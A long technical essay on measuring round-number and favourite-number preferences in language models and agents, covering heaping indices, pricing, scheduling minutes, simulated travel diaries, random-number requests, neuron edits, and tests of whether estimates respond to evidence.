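The computed best answer can change when other people round. If many rivals bid exactly 25, a bid of 26 beats them all for one more euro. This may explain why amounts just above multiples of 5 are so common, and a very good bidder's amounts could therefore heap at final digits 1 and 6. But bidders who allowed for their rivals' rounding gained only about 0.8% more than bidders who ignored it.

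A human reference has to match the task closely. Among those 100 items, the share of winning bids on multiples of 5 ranged from 25% to 54%. When bidders raised the price by more than the minimum early in an auction, multiples of 5 were six times as common as ordinary amounts.

The result also depends on which numbers the auditor counts as round. In *The Allure of Round Number Prices for Individual Investors*, Bloomfield, Chin and Craig (2024) analysed about 134 million transactions in US shares. Prices ending in 0 or 5 cents made up 21.34% of trades, barely more than the 20% expected from an even spread. Whole-dollar prices made up 3.73%, against an expected 1%. An auditor who looked only at multiples of 5 cents would miss most of the effect.

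The share of prices that are whole numbers also varies by market. Bloomfield and colleagues list earlier studies in which 18% of bitcoin prices and 62% of bids for newly listed Chinese shares were whole numbers, again compared with an expected 1%. In Hong Kong, the prices traders named in their orders clustered more than the prices at which shares changed hands. An auditor testing a model that names prices should therefore compare its prices with those that people name.

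### Why the best price is often round

Rounding costs a bidder money, but a seller may do best with a round price when the most that customers will pay tends to be a round number. Suppose 100 people are considering a boiler inspection. Of these, 15 would pay at most $40, 5 at most $42, 50 at most $45, 5 at most $47 and 25 at most $50. Each inspection costs the seller $25.

| Price | Buyers | Profit per sale | Total profit |
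| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 | 100 | $15 | $1,500 |
| $41 | 85 | $16 | $1,360 |
| $42 | 85 | $17 | $1,445 |
| $43 | 80 | $18 | $1,440 |
| $44 | 80 | $19 | $1,520 |
| $45 | 80 | $20 | $1,600 |
| $46 | 30 | $21 | $630 |
| $47 | 30 | $22 | $660 |
| $50 | 25 | $25 | $625 |

Raising the price from $43 to $45 drives nobody away, so the seller earns more. At $46, the 50 people with a limit of $45 leave. The best price always equals some customer's limit, since at any other price the seller could charge slightly more and keep every buyer. If most limits are multiples of 5, the best price usually is too.

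In this example the best price is always a round number. It is $40 if the inspection costs the seller less than $20, $45 if it costs from $20 to about $42.70, and $50 if it costs more. A seller who calculated perfectly would have a Whipple score of 500. A seller who smoothed out the customers' limits and charged $46 would lose 61% of the available profit.

Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved the general rule in *LLM-SAA* and tested whether language models can supply the customers' limits. They asked models how much more a shopper would pay for each of several upgraded versions of a basic cocoa product that costs 44 pesos in the Philippines. A program then chose the price that would be most profitable if those answers came from real customers. The researchers calculated how much that price would earn from real people, who had bid for the same products in an experiment.

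The number of willing buyers dropped sharply at many of the same prices in the model's data and the human data. The drops came where the extra payment was a multiple of 5. Because the extra payment was added to 44 pesos, the total prices at the drops ended in 4 or 9. As in the earlier tax example, an auditor who computed Whipple's index on the totals would miss the heaping.

When the product cost the seller between 0 and 32 pesos, prices based on GPT-4o's answers earned 92% of the best possible profit on average, compared with 88% for prices based on five real customers' answers and 72% for prices based on random amounts. When costs ranged up to 100 pesos, the model's prices earned 61% and the random ones 67%. High costs leave a narrow range of profitable prices, so small errors matter more.

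Baek and colleagues attribute most of the model's gain to amounts that end in 0 or 5. GPT-4o's amounts were further from the human ones than random amounts were, by one standard measure of distance between distributions, so the gain did not come from a good overall match. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on the shape of the demand curves. A more direct test would be to randomly shift the model's answers by a peso or two and measure how much profit is lost.

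The models did much worse with individuals. When they were given a description of a particular shopper, their predictions were off by an average of 22.4 pesos for that shopper and 23.1 pesos for a randomly chosen one. So a model can reproduce human rounding well enough to help a seller while making almost no use of the description of each customer.

Here the model played the customers and ordinary software set the price, so the results don't directly measure which price endings a model would choose as a seller. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) did have models set prices against rivals, but its main findings concern how high the prices were, so the two studies provide only indirect evidence on models' price endings.

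Anyone who counts price endings in such experiments should check which prices the software allows. Some of the agents that Bichler and colleagues tested chose from a fixed list, which limits the possible endings. Competition also affects which price is best. If two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one makes all the sales, a seller whose rival charges $50 earns the most in the short run by charging just under $50. A cluster of prices at $49 could therefore come from sound strategy or from the many prices ending in 9 in a model's training text.

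### Reporting excess heaping

The rescaled index b works with any of these references if the auditor sets the expected share e to the reference's share of round answers instead of 0.20. Suppose a bidding agent puts 50% of its bids on multiples of 5. Against a uniform reference, the excess is 30 percentage points and b is 0.38. Against the human bidders, the excess is 19 points and b is 0.28. The auditor should report both results and name the reference for each, because only the first counts the rounding that the agent shares with people.

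For the seller of boiler inspections, the reference share is 100%, so b is undefined. The auditor should instead report how often the model gives a price that isn't round.

A small reference sample adds error to the comparison. If the model's 50% comes from 1,000 independent bids and the auditor treats the human 31% as exact, the 95% margin of error on the excess is about 3 points, but it rises to about 10 points if the 31% comes from only 100 human bids. The tasks also need to match. Because rounding varied so much between auction items, the auditor should compare the model with people item by item and then average the differences.

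A model can match the reference's share of round numbers and still set bad prices. If it always charged $50 for the boiler inspection, it would have the right share of multiples of 5 but would lose 61% of the profit when the cost is $25. The total variation distance between the model's and the reference's distributions of full answers, computed separately for each cost, would reveal the problem. If the auditor can compute the best answer, though, the money lost is a better summary than any index.

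### Minutes past the hour

Only 2 of the 60 minutes in an hour (3.3%) are :00 or :30, but people have good reasons to start meetings then, since those times are easy to remember and fit with the meetings before and after. For an agent that books meetings, the fair comparison is therefore the attendees' calendars. Background jobs such as nightly backups don't have attendees, so the uniform distribution is usually a fair comparison for them.

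Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can run a prompt at a set time or at regular intervals, for example to check whether a software build has finished. According to Anthropic's documentation, tasks do not run exactly on schedule, because many sessions would then call its servers at the same moment. A recurring task can start late by up to half its interval, with a maximum of 30 minutes. An hourly task can therefore be up to 30 minutes late, and a task that runs every ten minutes can be up to 5 minutes late. Tasks that run every five minutes are not delayed.

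One-off tasks scheduled for :00 or :30 run up to 90 seconds early, while those scheduled for any other minute run on time. Anthropic gives no separate reason for treating :00 and :30 differently, but it's probably because requests pile up at those times. Anthropic advises users who need exact timing to pick a minute such as 9:03 instead of 9:00.

These rules suggest that the company is concerned about crowding at popular times. They are weak evidence about the model's own preferences, because users can choose :00 themselves, for example by asking for a reminder at 9, and the documentation has no figures on how often the model chose the time instead.

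The model has more freedom when a user asks for repeated checks without giving an interval. After each check, Claude chooses a delay of one minute to one hour, and Claude Code prints the delay with the reason for it. An auditor could compare those delays with what was happening at the time.

The audit should use the times the model requested, because the software changes them afterwards. Claude Code stores fixed schedules in cron, a standard format for repeating tasks, and rounds an interval that does not fit, such as 7 or 90 minutes, to the nearest one that does. It then adds the delay, so a task scheduled for :07 and :37 with a 14-minute delay runs at :21 and :51.

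### Simulated days

Researchers who simulate traffic have asked language models to invent people's daily timetables without specifying the times. In *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models*, Golrokh Amin, Rhoads and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 write a weekday travel diary for each of 2,143 invented residents of Connecticut. They compared these diaries with a travel survey and with diaries from statistical models fitted to that survey. Llama 3's diaries were more realistic overall than the statistical models' diaries, but less realistic in how long people spent between trips.

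That comparison can't reveal much about rounding because it sorts the time between trips into six broad bands, such as 30 to 60 minutes. A model could round all its times to the nearest 5 minutes with little effect on its score.

The researchers also print three sample diaries, in which all 18 departure and arrival times are multiples of 5. This would be almost impossible if minutes were evenly spread, but an even spread is an unfair comparison because people probably rounded their times in the human survey too. Golrokh Amin and colleagues point out that the survey contains no trips shorter than 5 minutes.

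The durations and distances in the samples are more worrying. All nine trips are by car and last 45 to 55 minutes, whether they cover 3.1 miles or 12.1. In the survey, the average trip took about 16 minutes and covered 5 miles. A 4.8-mile trip appears in all three diaries, although the residents live in different neighbourhoods. Nine trips that the researchers selected as illustrations are very weak evidence. Still, none of the distances ends in 0 or 5, so their Whipple score is 0 despite the repetition.

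*Urban Mobility Assessment Using LLMs* (Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser, 2024) reports similar signs on a larger scale, in simulated travel surveys for five US metropolitan areas. In GPT-4's surveys, average daily travel time was between 2.52 and 2.58 hours in all five areas. The real averages were much lower and varied more, from 1.52 hours around Dallas to 1.75 around Washington. A version of Llama-2 trained on 10,000 real survey responses came far closer, with averages of 1.44 to 1.69 hours. An auditor who checked only the minutes at which trips started would have missed the error in GPT-4's totals.

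Some simulations fix the possible minutes in advance. *GenWorld* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 200,000 residents who each make a decision every 15 minutes. If decisions fall on the quarter-hour, so do the actions that follow them, and the fair reference has only four possible minutes (00, 15, 30 and 45).

Instead of calling a model for every decision, Li and colleagues query it beforehand about a limited set of situations and store the probabilities of its answers. Their 196,608 simulated residents then draw their actions from the stored probabilities. If the model favoured leaving home at 8:00, that preference could spread to the whole simulated city. Li and colleagues describe their test cases as diagnostics of the software and leave calibrated traffic forecasts to future work.

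### When many agents choose the same time

A choice that is reasonable for one agent can cause trouble when thousands make it. Suppose 6,000 agents each schedule one hourly job on a server that can start 150 jobs a minute, and any minute suits each job equally well. If every agent picks a minute at random, about 100 jobs arrive each minute, with a standard deviation of 10, and the server almost never overloads. If 40% of the agents pick :00, 2,400 jobs arrive in that minute, which is 16 times the server's capacity.

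Agents can also crowd a resource without favouring a particular time, if they react to events in the same way. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested groups of three or four model agents that shared a resource with room for one or two. In each round, every agent decided whether to request a unit. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was room or for holding back when there was not, and otherwise lost a point. The agents could not communicate, but they all saw the number of requests in recent rounds.

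The researchers compared the agents with a simple random rule that matches average demand to capacity. If three agents share one unit and each requests it with probability 1/3, two or more request it, overloading the resource, in 25.9% of rounds. If four agents share two units and each requests one with probability 1/2, they overload the resource in 31.25% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and the larger ones in 72.5%.

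Mori and Johnson blame similar reasoning from a shared history. If the last few rounds were quiet, every agent may conclude that now is a good time to make a request. For N agents that each make a request with probability p, the variance of the total is:

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + ρ × (N − 1)]

Here ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions. The term in square brackets is the same as Kish's design effect for repeated answers. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.05, this term is about 51, so the typical swing in demand is about seven times as large as with independent agents.

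The scoring rule probably explains part of the overload, however. With three agents and one unit, requesting and holding back score equally well when each agent requests half the time. Independent agents that did this would overload the resource in 50% of rounds, and the equivalent figure for four agents and two units is about 57%. The smaller models' rate is in that range, so similar reasoning may contribute little to it. The larger models' rate is harder to explain this way, but the researchers did not fully control the comparison between model sizes, and groups of three or four agents are far smaller than groups of thousands.

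Crowding also limits what an auditor can learn from comparing a model with people. If people schedule 40% of their background jobs at :00 and a model does the same, the model heaps no more than people do, but 6,000 copies of it would still overload the server. For a shared resource, the reference should be a spread of requests that the system can handle, even if no individual user would have chosen it. Operators can create such a spread by shifting run times at random, but this doesn't change the model's preference for :00.

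## Measuring what a model picks when every answer is equally good

A model's preference for round numbers such as 500 or times ending in :00 is hard to measure on real tasks, because the round answer may be correct. Asking for any number from 1 to N avoids this problem. 17 is no better an answer than 18, so if a model keeps answering 17, the cause is either the model or the wording of the request.

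Huang and Liu point out that equally valid answers need not be equally likely. A model that answers 17 every time it is asked for "a number between 1 and 30" has made no mistake. If the user asks for a random number, always answering 17 is a mistake, because the answers to many such requests should be spread evenly over the range. Both requests reveal the model's preference, but the uniform distribution is the right reference only when the user asks for a random number. In that case, the total variation distance from uniform measures how far the model is from doing what the user asked.

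### Counting replies

The simplest procedure is to send the same request many times in separate conversations and count the answers. This works with any model, even if its internals are private. Javier Coronado-Blázquez made 75,600 such calls for *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, 100 for each combination of six models, seven languages, six temperatures and three number ranges. Between 1 and 10, the usual answer was 7, and Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 gave it about 80% of the time. The rate also varied by language. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in all 100 English calls but in only 34 of the 100 Japanese ones. Between 1 and 100, the most common answers were 37, 47 and 73.

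Asking a model for a number 100 times will reveal a strong favourite but little else. A number that the model picks 1% of the time will be missing from 37% of such samples, so an auditor who never sees the number 50 can't tell whether the model avoids it. Many programs also discard the least probable tokens before drawing one, so the tally reflects both that step and the model's own preferences.

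Each number has to come from a separate call, because a model that writes several in one reply can adjust the later ones to the earlier ones. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked five models for ten decisions per reply, each of which should be "1" with a probability of 15%. Independent draws would produce exactly one "1" in about 35% of replies and none in about 20%. Most of the models clustered heavily on exactly one "1", while Qwen 3 wrote none in 98.8% of cases. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions and got different results from lists than from separate calls. Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014), in *Not all numbers are equal*, found a similar difference in people. Adults who produce a random sequence from 1 to 10 favour small numbers, whereas people who name a single number tend to favour 7.

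### Adding up exact probabilities

If the model's token probabilities are available, the auditor can calculate the distribution of answers instead of estimating it. In practice this requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Ansari did it as follows:

1. Fix the prompt. It asks for a random integer between 1 and N, inclusive, and tells the model to reply with only the number.
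2. List two spellings of every integer, one with a space in front and one without. Most models treat "17" and " 17" as different tokens with very different probabilities, so scoring only one of them gives a plausible but wrong result.
3. For each spelling, multiply the token probabilities and the probability of stopping there (the stop factor), as in the earlier formula for P(17). End-of-reply markers and line breaks both count as stopping.
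4. Add the results for the two spellings to get P(n), the probability of the complete answer n.
5. Add up P(n) for all the integers from 1 to N. Ansari calls this total the valid mass. It is the probability that the reply is a bare number in the range.
6. Divide each P(n) by the valid mass, so that the N shares add up to 1. This step is called renormalising.

Suppose a model writes "17" with probability 0.10 and then stops with probability 0.9, for a combined probability of 0.09. It writes " 17", with a leading space, with probability 0.04 and then stops with probability 0.75, for a combined probability of 0.03. P(17) is therefore 0.12. If the valid mass is 0.60, 17 makes up 0.12 ÷ 0.60, or 20%, of the model's valid answers.

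For a range of 1 to 100, the procedure takes at most 200 short runs of the model and has no sampling error. Ansari presents the measurement as new, but Huang and Liu credit an earlier paper, *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* by Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, with scoring the probabilities of candidate numbers and measuring how often answers fall in the allowed range.

The valid mass can change the conclusion. At N = 30, the base version of Mistral-7B had a distance from uniform of only 0.061, which would make it the most uniform model in Ansari's data, but its valid mass was 0.027, so that figure describes less than 3% of what it would write. Ansari left out every case with a valid mass below 0.10. The stop factor also matters. When choosing from 1 to 5, the tuned Mistral model gave the digit 3 a probability of 0.797 but almost never stopped there, so it gave almost no complete answers to compare.

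The method is also not quite exact. It skips unusual spellings, such as "1" followed by "7" in a model that has a single token for 17, and its results depend slightly on the hardware. Two machines that ran the same models with different rounding agreed on the favourite integer in 96.2% of conditions. Under greedy decoding, they agreed in 117 of 125. The disagreements come from near-ties, where a tiny rounding difference changes the top choice and therefore the whole answer.

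Measuring the answer distribution is even harder for models that write out their reasoning first. With its normal settings, Qwen3-0.6B starts its reply with a marker that opens its reasoning, so the probability of an immediate number is practically zero. Computing the exact answer distribution would require accounting for every reasoning text the model could write. Ansari switched reasoning off for the Qwen3 models, so the results may not apply to their default mode.

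Counting replies is the only practical option for a reasoning model. Coronado-Blázquez tested six models, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Its reasoning could run for several minutes, and included suggestions to use dice, the digits of pi or the current time, and as many as 40 candidate numbers before the final answer. The final answers were slightly more varied than those of most other models but still far from uniform.

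### What instruction tuning changes

Ansari measured 18 lines of open-weight models, all with at most 8 billion parameters, at N = 5, 10, 20, 30 and 100. In 15 of the lines, both the base and the tuned version gave usable answers. The base models continued a text with two worked examples, while the tuned models received the request as a chat message, with the start of the reply ("Answer: ") already written. Both therefore had to produce the number at the same point, although their prompts could not be identical.

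At N = 30, the tuned version was less uniform in all 15 pairs. The largest change was in gemma-3-4b, whose distance from uniform rose from 0.135 to 0.966, out of a maximum of 0.967. The smallest was in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260. The token-sampling software explains little of this, since discarding the least probable 5% added a median of only 0.035 to the distance.

For each of three groups of numbers, the table shows the probability the models gave the group divided by the group's share under a uniform distribution. A value of 1.00 means no preference. The two groups of round numbers leave out 1 and N, and all values are medians.

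| Group | Models | N = 20 | N = 30 | N = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The endpoints, 1 and N | Base | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| | Tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiples of 10 | Base | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| | Tuned | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | Base | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| | Tuned | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The last column is the most reliable because only one multiple of 10 lies strictly between 1 and 20, and only two between 1 and 30. Adding up these medians at N = 100 gives a Whipple's index of roughly 98 for the base models and 8 for the tuned ones.

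The base models picked multiples of 10 only about as often as chance would predict. This is surprising if corpus frequency drives these choices, because round numbers are far more common in text than their neighbours. Asking for a random number may be enough to suppress the effect of frequency. The two worked examples may also have contributed, since their answers were 4 and 9.

Tuning did not give the models a common favourite at every N. At N = 10, 7 was the most probable answer in 28 of 33 tuned conditions (most models count twice, once with the reply started for them and once without). At N = 100, 42 was the most probable answer in more conditions than any other number, but in only 13 of 33. The base model's favourite also does not reliably predict the tuned model's. From base to tuned model, the probability of 17 at N = 30 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. In Qwen3-1.7B it fell from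 5.34 times the uniform share to 0.01 times, and the tuned model almost always answered 15.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found from sampled answers that base models are better than aligned models at producing random numbers. Comparing a model before and after tuning doesn't show whether the instructions or simply the extra training caused the difference. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, separated the two. They asked models to draw from five simple distributions, such as a fair coin and a uniform choice from 1 to 5, and measured the average distance between the models' draws and the requested distributions. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.203 in the base model and 0.540 in the tuned one. It was 0.168 in a third version trained on trillions of further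 tokens without instructions, so extra training alone did not increase the distance.

Jang and colleagues also measured OLMo-2 after each of its three tuning stages, and the distance rose each time, from 0.236 to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442. They then applied only a fraction of the weight changes from tuning. The distance grew with the fraction, and grew further when they increased the changes by 25%. These experiments are good evidence that instruction tuning causes the narrowing, at least in small models. But the three base models the researchers tested were also unreliable, and all of them failed on both of the uneven five-way distributions.

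Only the developers can enumerate a closed model's answers this way, but sampled replies show the same narrowness. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls asking for a number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of calls asking for a number from 1 to 10. When they told it not to pick 42, it switched to another favourite, answering 37 in 52% of calls. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini and Qwen3 models also failed to choose evenly from 0 to 9 in independent calls.

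### How people pick random numbers

In 1976, the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka reported asking 558 passersby for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Three earlier studies brought the total to 1,770 answers, of which 28.4% were 7. The writer Ian Leslie describes their follow-up experiments. When the range was 6 to 15, only about 17% chose 7. The share was similar when the experimenter asked for a number from 0 to 9 and casually added "like 7". When asked for a number in the twenties, 28% of people chose 27, but only 15% chose 77 when asked for one in the seventies.

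If people simply liked 7, these changes should have had little effect. Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous. The endpoints look too obvious, 5 is the traditional midpoint, and the other digits are even or multiples of 3, which leaves 7.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, turned this idea into a formula:

randomness(x) = log [P(x | random) ÷ P(x | regular)]

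The numerator is 1/10 for every digit. The denominator assumes that someone first picks a pattern and then picks evenly among its members. The patterns are multiples of 2, multiples of 3, multiples of 5, powers of 2, and the single numbers 0, 1 and 9 as endpoints. Pure chance is the eighth option, which keeps the denominator above zero. With equal weight on all eight, the ratio inside the brackets is 8 for the digit 7, which fits none of the patterns, about 1.3 for 6, and about 0.4 for 0.

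The formula's ranking of the ten digits had a correlation of 0.99 with how often people chose them, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the patterns came partly from Kubovy and Psotka's explanation of the same data. Arithmetic also can't fully explain people's preferences, since the favourite digit varies between countries. Gauvrit and Delahaye (2011), in *A short note on number preference*, cite studies in which people in Nigeria chose 9 more often than 7 and people in Turkey preferred 3. They suggest that culture may influence which patterns people notice.

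Tuned models only partly match this account. They avoid the endpoints almost completely, and at N = 100 most of them favour odd numbers, but they show little sign of avoiding midpoints. They are also far more predictable than people. Leslie cites a test in which GPT answered 7 in 92 of 100 calls, Claude in 90 and Gemini in all 100, compared with 28% of people.

Ansari found no human counterpart in Kubovy and Psotka's work to the models' avoidance of round numbers. But Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal YouTube survey of 200,000 people in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100, so the models could have picked up a human habit from their tuning data. Ansari did not test this, saying that the tuning data is not public for any of the models. However, Jang and colleagues describe OLMo-2's full pipeline as released, so it should be possible to check at least that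 model.

Coronado-Blázquez also argues against a simple frequency explanation, because 1 is the most common leading digit in ordinary text, yet the models hardly ever answered 1 (Gemini 2.0 with Japanese prompts was an exception). The models' answers might depend instead on how often a number appears where people are choosing at random, which a plain count of digits would not capture.

### Editing single neurons

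Huang and Liu looked for the preference inside three related Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. In each model, they chose one neuron, a single value that the network computes at each token, for its effect on replies to requests for a number from 1 to 40. When they set that neuron to zero while the model ran on new wordings of the request, the share of replies that were 17 rose from 2% to 77% in Qwen3-4B, from 0% to 69% in a variant of that model, and from 15% to 95% in Qwen3-8B. But zeroing any one of 100 randomly chosen neurons raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.003.

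The edit that changed Qwen3-4B's answer from 17 to 15 is weaker evidence of control because the researchers had picked a prompt where the two numbers were close. The edit lowered 17 from 0.60 to 0.49 and raised 15 from 0.40 to 0.51. On a wording where 17 had a much larger lead, editing the same neuron shifted the values in the same direction, but the answer stayed at 17. In two larger models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, the search found no single neuron that met its criteria.

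A neuron that can change the answer may still have little to do with why the model normally gives it. To test this, Huang and Liu ran the models on an ordinary request and on one for a uniformly random number. The two requests produced very different answer distributions. They then copied the chosen neuron's value from one run into the other. On average, this removed less than 2% of the difference between the distributions in each of the three models, so most of the wording's effect must come through other parts of the network. Huang and Liu do not determine where the preference for 17 came from in training or what normally activates the neuron.

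### Requests that state the odds

When a model is asked for a random number from 1 to N, every answer should be equally likely. Yang and Zhang varied the probabilities, asking for a "1" with a stated probability and a "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls at each setting. When they asked for "1" with 45% probability, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 2% of calls. Even at 49% it almost always answered "0", and just above 50% it switched to "1". Raising the temperature to the maximum had essentially no effect, and all seven other models they tested behaved similarly.

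The models could often work out the right mix. In one problem, a piece of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and earlier counts of 1,000 and 1,500 implied assigning it to the first gene 40% of the time. All five models given the problem reached that conclusion in their reasoning but almost never chose the first gene. Jang and colleagues measured the same gap in GPT-4o. Its average distance from the requested distribution was 0.52 when it produced one outcome per call, but 0.03 when it described the distribution in a single reply. An auditor therefore can't learn how a model chooses by asking it what spread of answers it would give.

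Yang and Zhang also measured how strong a built-in preference is. When "sun" and "moon" should each appear half the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured "sun". When the request lowered "sun" to 49%, the model stopped answering "sun" altogether, so the preference had no visible effect against a difference of two percentage points.

### Random picks and estimates

These results don't support measuring a model's number preferences once, with a quick random-number test, and then using them to correct its cost estimates. When choosing a random number from 1 to 100, tuned models almost never pick a multiple of 10, while an agent that keeps answering 500 does the opposite. The table's medians include three close relatives of Llama 3, the model that put all 18 printed times in its travel diaries on multiples of 5. A correction based on random picks would push estimates towards round numbers when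 they may already have too many.

Human preferences depend on the question too. In *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, Nelson (2013) asked one group of people for a random number from 1 to 100 and another for their favourite. The popularity of each number correlated at only 0.48 between the groups, and the random numbers were larger on average (46.9 against 30.7). Changing the upper limit can be enough to change a model's preference. In Huang and Liu's tests, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.79 when the range was 1 to 30, but only 2% of its unedited replies were 17 when the range was 1 to 40. The two figures come from different prompts and measures, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Ansari used one main wording, in English, so the exact ratios could easily change with another wording.

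The "sun" and "moon" result suggests that a preference might also matter much less once something favours one answer. That may not hold for estimates, because evidence about a boiler repair scattered over forty invoices is harder to weigh than a stated 49% against 51%.

Enumeration also works for estimates. With an open-weight model, an auditor could ask for the cost of a boiler repair without supplying any invoices and score every whole-dollar amount up to $2,000, which would take about 4,000 short runs. The scores would show exactly how much probability the model gives to $500 compared with $490 or $510. The auditor would then have to compare these probabilities with the spread of real repair bills instead of a uniform distribution.

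## Testing whether the answer moves with the evidence

A model that is biased towards $500 when it has no invoices may still estimate well when it has forty. The bias could disappear once the model has amounts to average, or it could outweigh all forty invoices. To find out, an auditor changes the invoice amounts, keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and records how far the answer moves.

### Building the matched prompts

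For the boiler repairs, the steps are:

1. Write one prompt in the form the agent meets in normal use, with its instructions, a description of the building and the forty invoices.
2. Draw a target average at random between $200 and $1,200, and multiply all forty amounts by whatever factor produces it. Do this afresh for each new prompt.
3. Draw the approval limit at random too, independently of the invoices.
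4. Write control prompts with no invoices, and others in which the invoices are there but the amounts are illegible.
5. Send every prompt in a separate conversation, and send some of them several times unchanged to see how much the answers vary on their own.

The range of averages has to be much wider than the agent's rounding. If the averages ran only from $460 to $540, an agent that rounded to the nearest $100 would answer $500 every time and would appear to ignore the invoices. The amounts also have to be believable, since a sensible estimator might distrust invoices averaging $40,000 for a boiler repair. The format should stay as it is in normal use. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that small models' estimates followed a written-out list of 64 coin tosses less closely than a count of the same tosses.

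Most of the averages should be far from what the model would guess anyway. If real invoices average about $500, an agent that always answers 500 looks accurate. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) found this problem in compliance checks, where a model decides whether something breaks a given rule. When the rule was deleted, replaced or negated, many of the correct verdicts from five models stayed the same. The models responded much more to these changes when the rule determined the outcome, so in the other cases they may have reached the right verdict from general knowledge. Accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the information it is given.

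Decisions with only two answers need a different choice of cases, because an agent that approves or rejects repairs will change its answer only when the case is near its threshold. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) started with close calls, which are requests that a model approves in 25% to 75% of repeated decisions. The researchers then wrote near-copies of each request with one to five facts changed, some favouring approval and others denial. Four decisions per request were too few to identify close calls reliably. The researchers picked 65 requests after a DeepSeek model had decided each one four times, but only 24 stayed between 25% and 75% over 34 further decisions.

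### Slope, error and mutual information

The auditor fits this equation to the answers:

answer = a + s × (average of the invoices) + g × (approval limit)

The slope s measures how much the answer changes with the evidence. If s is 0.6, raising the average by $100 raises the answer by $60. The slope g measures how much the answer changes with the approval limit, and it should be 0 because the limit isn't evidence about the cost.

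The slope s should be close to 1 with forty recent and relevant invoices, and lower with only two. So the auditor has to decide what slope to expect before looking at the results.

Estimating a slope takes far fewer calls than estimating a heaping index. Averages drawn evenly from $200 to $1,200 have a standard deviation of about $289. If the answers scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of $150, forty prompts give the slope a standard error of 0.08 and a 95% margin of about ±0.16, which is easily precise enough to tell a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.

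A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct, though. An agent that adds $200 to every average has a slope of exactly 1 and is always wrong by $200. The auditor should also report the mean absolute error, the average distance between the answer and the correct figure.

Jhang used both measures on the medical-style test problems described earlier, after converting the probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). On that scale, a correct reasoner's slope on the base rate is exactly 1. When the numbers came in tidy tables and the models answered directly, all the models, including the small Qwen3-8B, had slopes close to 1 and small errors. When Jhang put the numbers into a story instead, Qwen3-8B missed the correct probability by 29.9 percentage points on average, and GPT-4o-mini missed it by 10.9. Those averages come from only four problems per model, but Qwen3-8B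 did so much worse on stories than on tables that a test on tidy tables is a poor guide to how an agent handles a folder of invoices.

Slope can also miss a relationship that isn't a straight line. Mutual information covers any kind of relationship between the evidence E and the answer A:

I(E; A) = Σ p(e, a) × log₂ [p(e, a) ÷ (p(e) × p(a))]

The sum runs over every pair of an evidence value e and an answer a, and p(e, a) is how often the pair occurs. If the answers are independent of the evidence, p(e, a) equals p(e) × p(a), so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0. The total is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to know which half of the range the evidence was in. With 100 equally common evidence values, the maximum is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, which an agent reaches if it gives a different answer to each value.

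### Four invented agents

Suppose four agents must each report a quantity that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and the prompt always contains enough evidence to work it out exactly. Agent A works it out and rounds to the nearest 5. Agent B always answers 50, and Agent C always answers 47. Agent D ignores the evidence and picks a whole number from 46 to 55 uniformly at random.

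| Agent | Whipple's index | Myers' index, without blending | Slope | Mean error | Mutual information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: rounds to the nearest 5 | 500 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 4.37 |
| B: always 50 | 500 | 90 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| C: always 47 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 25.1 | 0 |
| D: random, 46 to 55 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 25.1 | 0 |

Agent A's average error is 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2, because among any five consecutive true values, one is a multiple of 5 and needs no rounding, two are 1 away from the nearest multiple, and two are 2 away. Agent A also loses about 2.3 of the 6.64 bits, because it no longer distinguishes between values that round to the same number.

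Agents A and B get the same score on Whipple's index, although A's answers are nearly right and B's are useless. Agent D gets a perfect score on both indices because its answers run from 46 to 55, a range that contains each final digit once, and so show no digit preference. Yet its mean error is about twenty times that of agent A. An auditor who relied on the indices would approve agent D and reject agent A.

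The total variation distance over whole answers would detect agent D, because its answers cover only ten of the 100 values. But it would not detect an agent that ignored the evidence and always drew at random from the full range, because that agent's answers would have exactly the same distribution as the true values. We could detect that agent only by changing the evidence.

A fifth agent shows why an auditor should measure mutual information as well as slope. It answers 25 when the true value is 50 or less and 75 when it is more. Its slope of 0.75 looks good, but its answers convey only one bit of information and have a mean error of 12.5. A plot of answers against evidence would show the single step if the auditor used several evidence values rather than just one low and one high.

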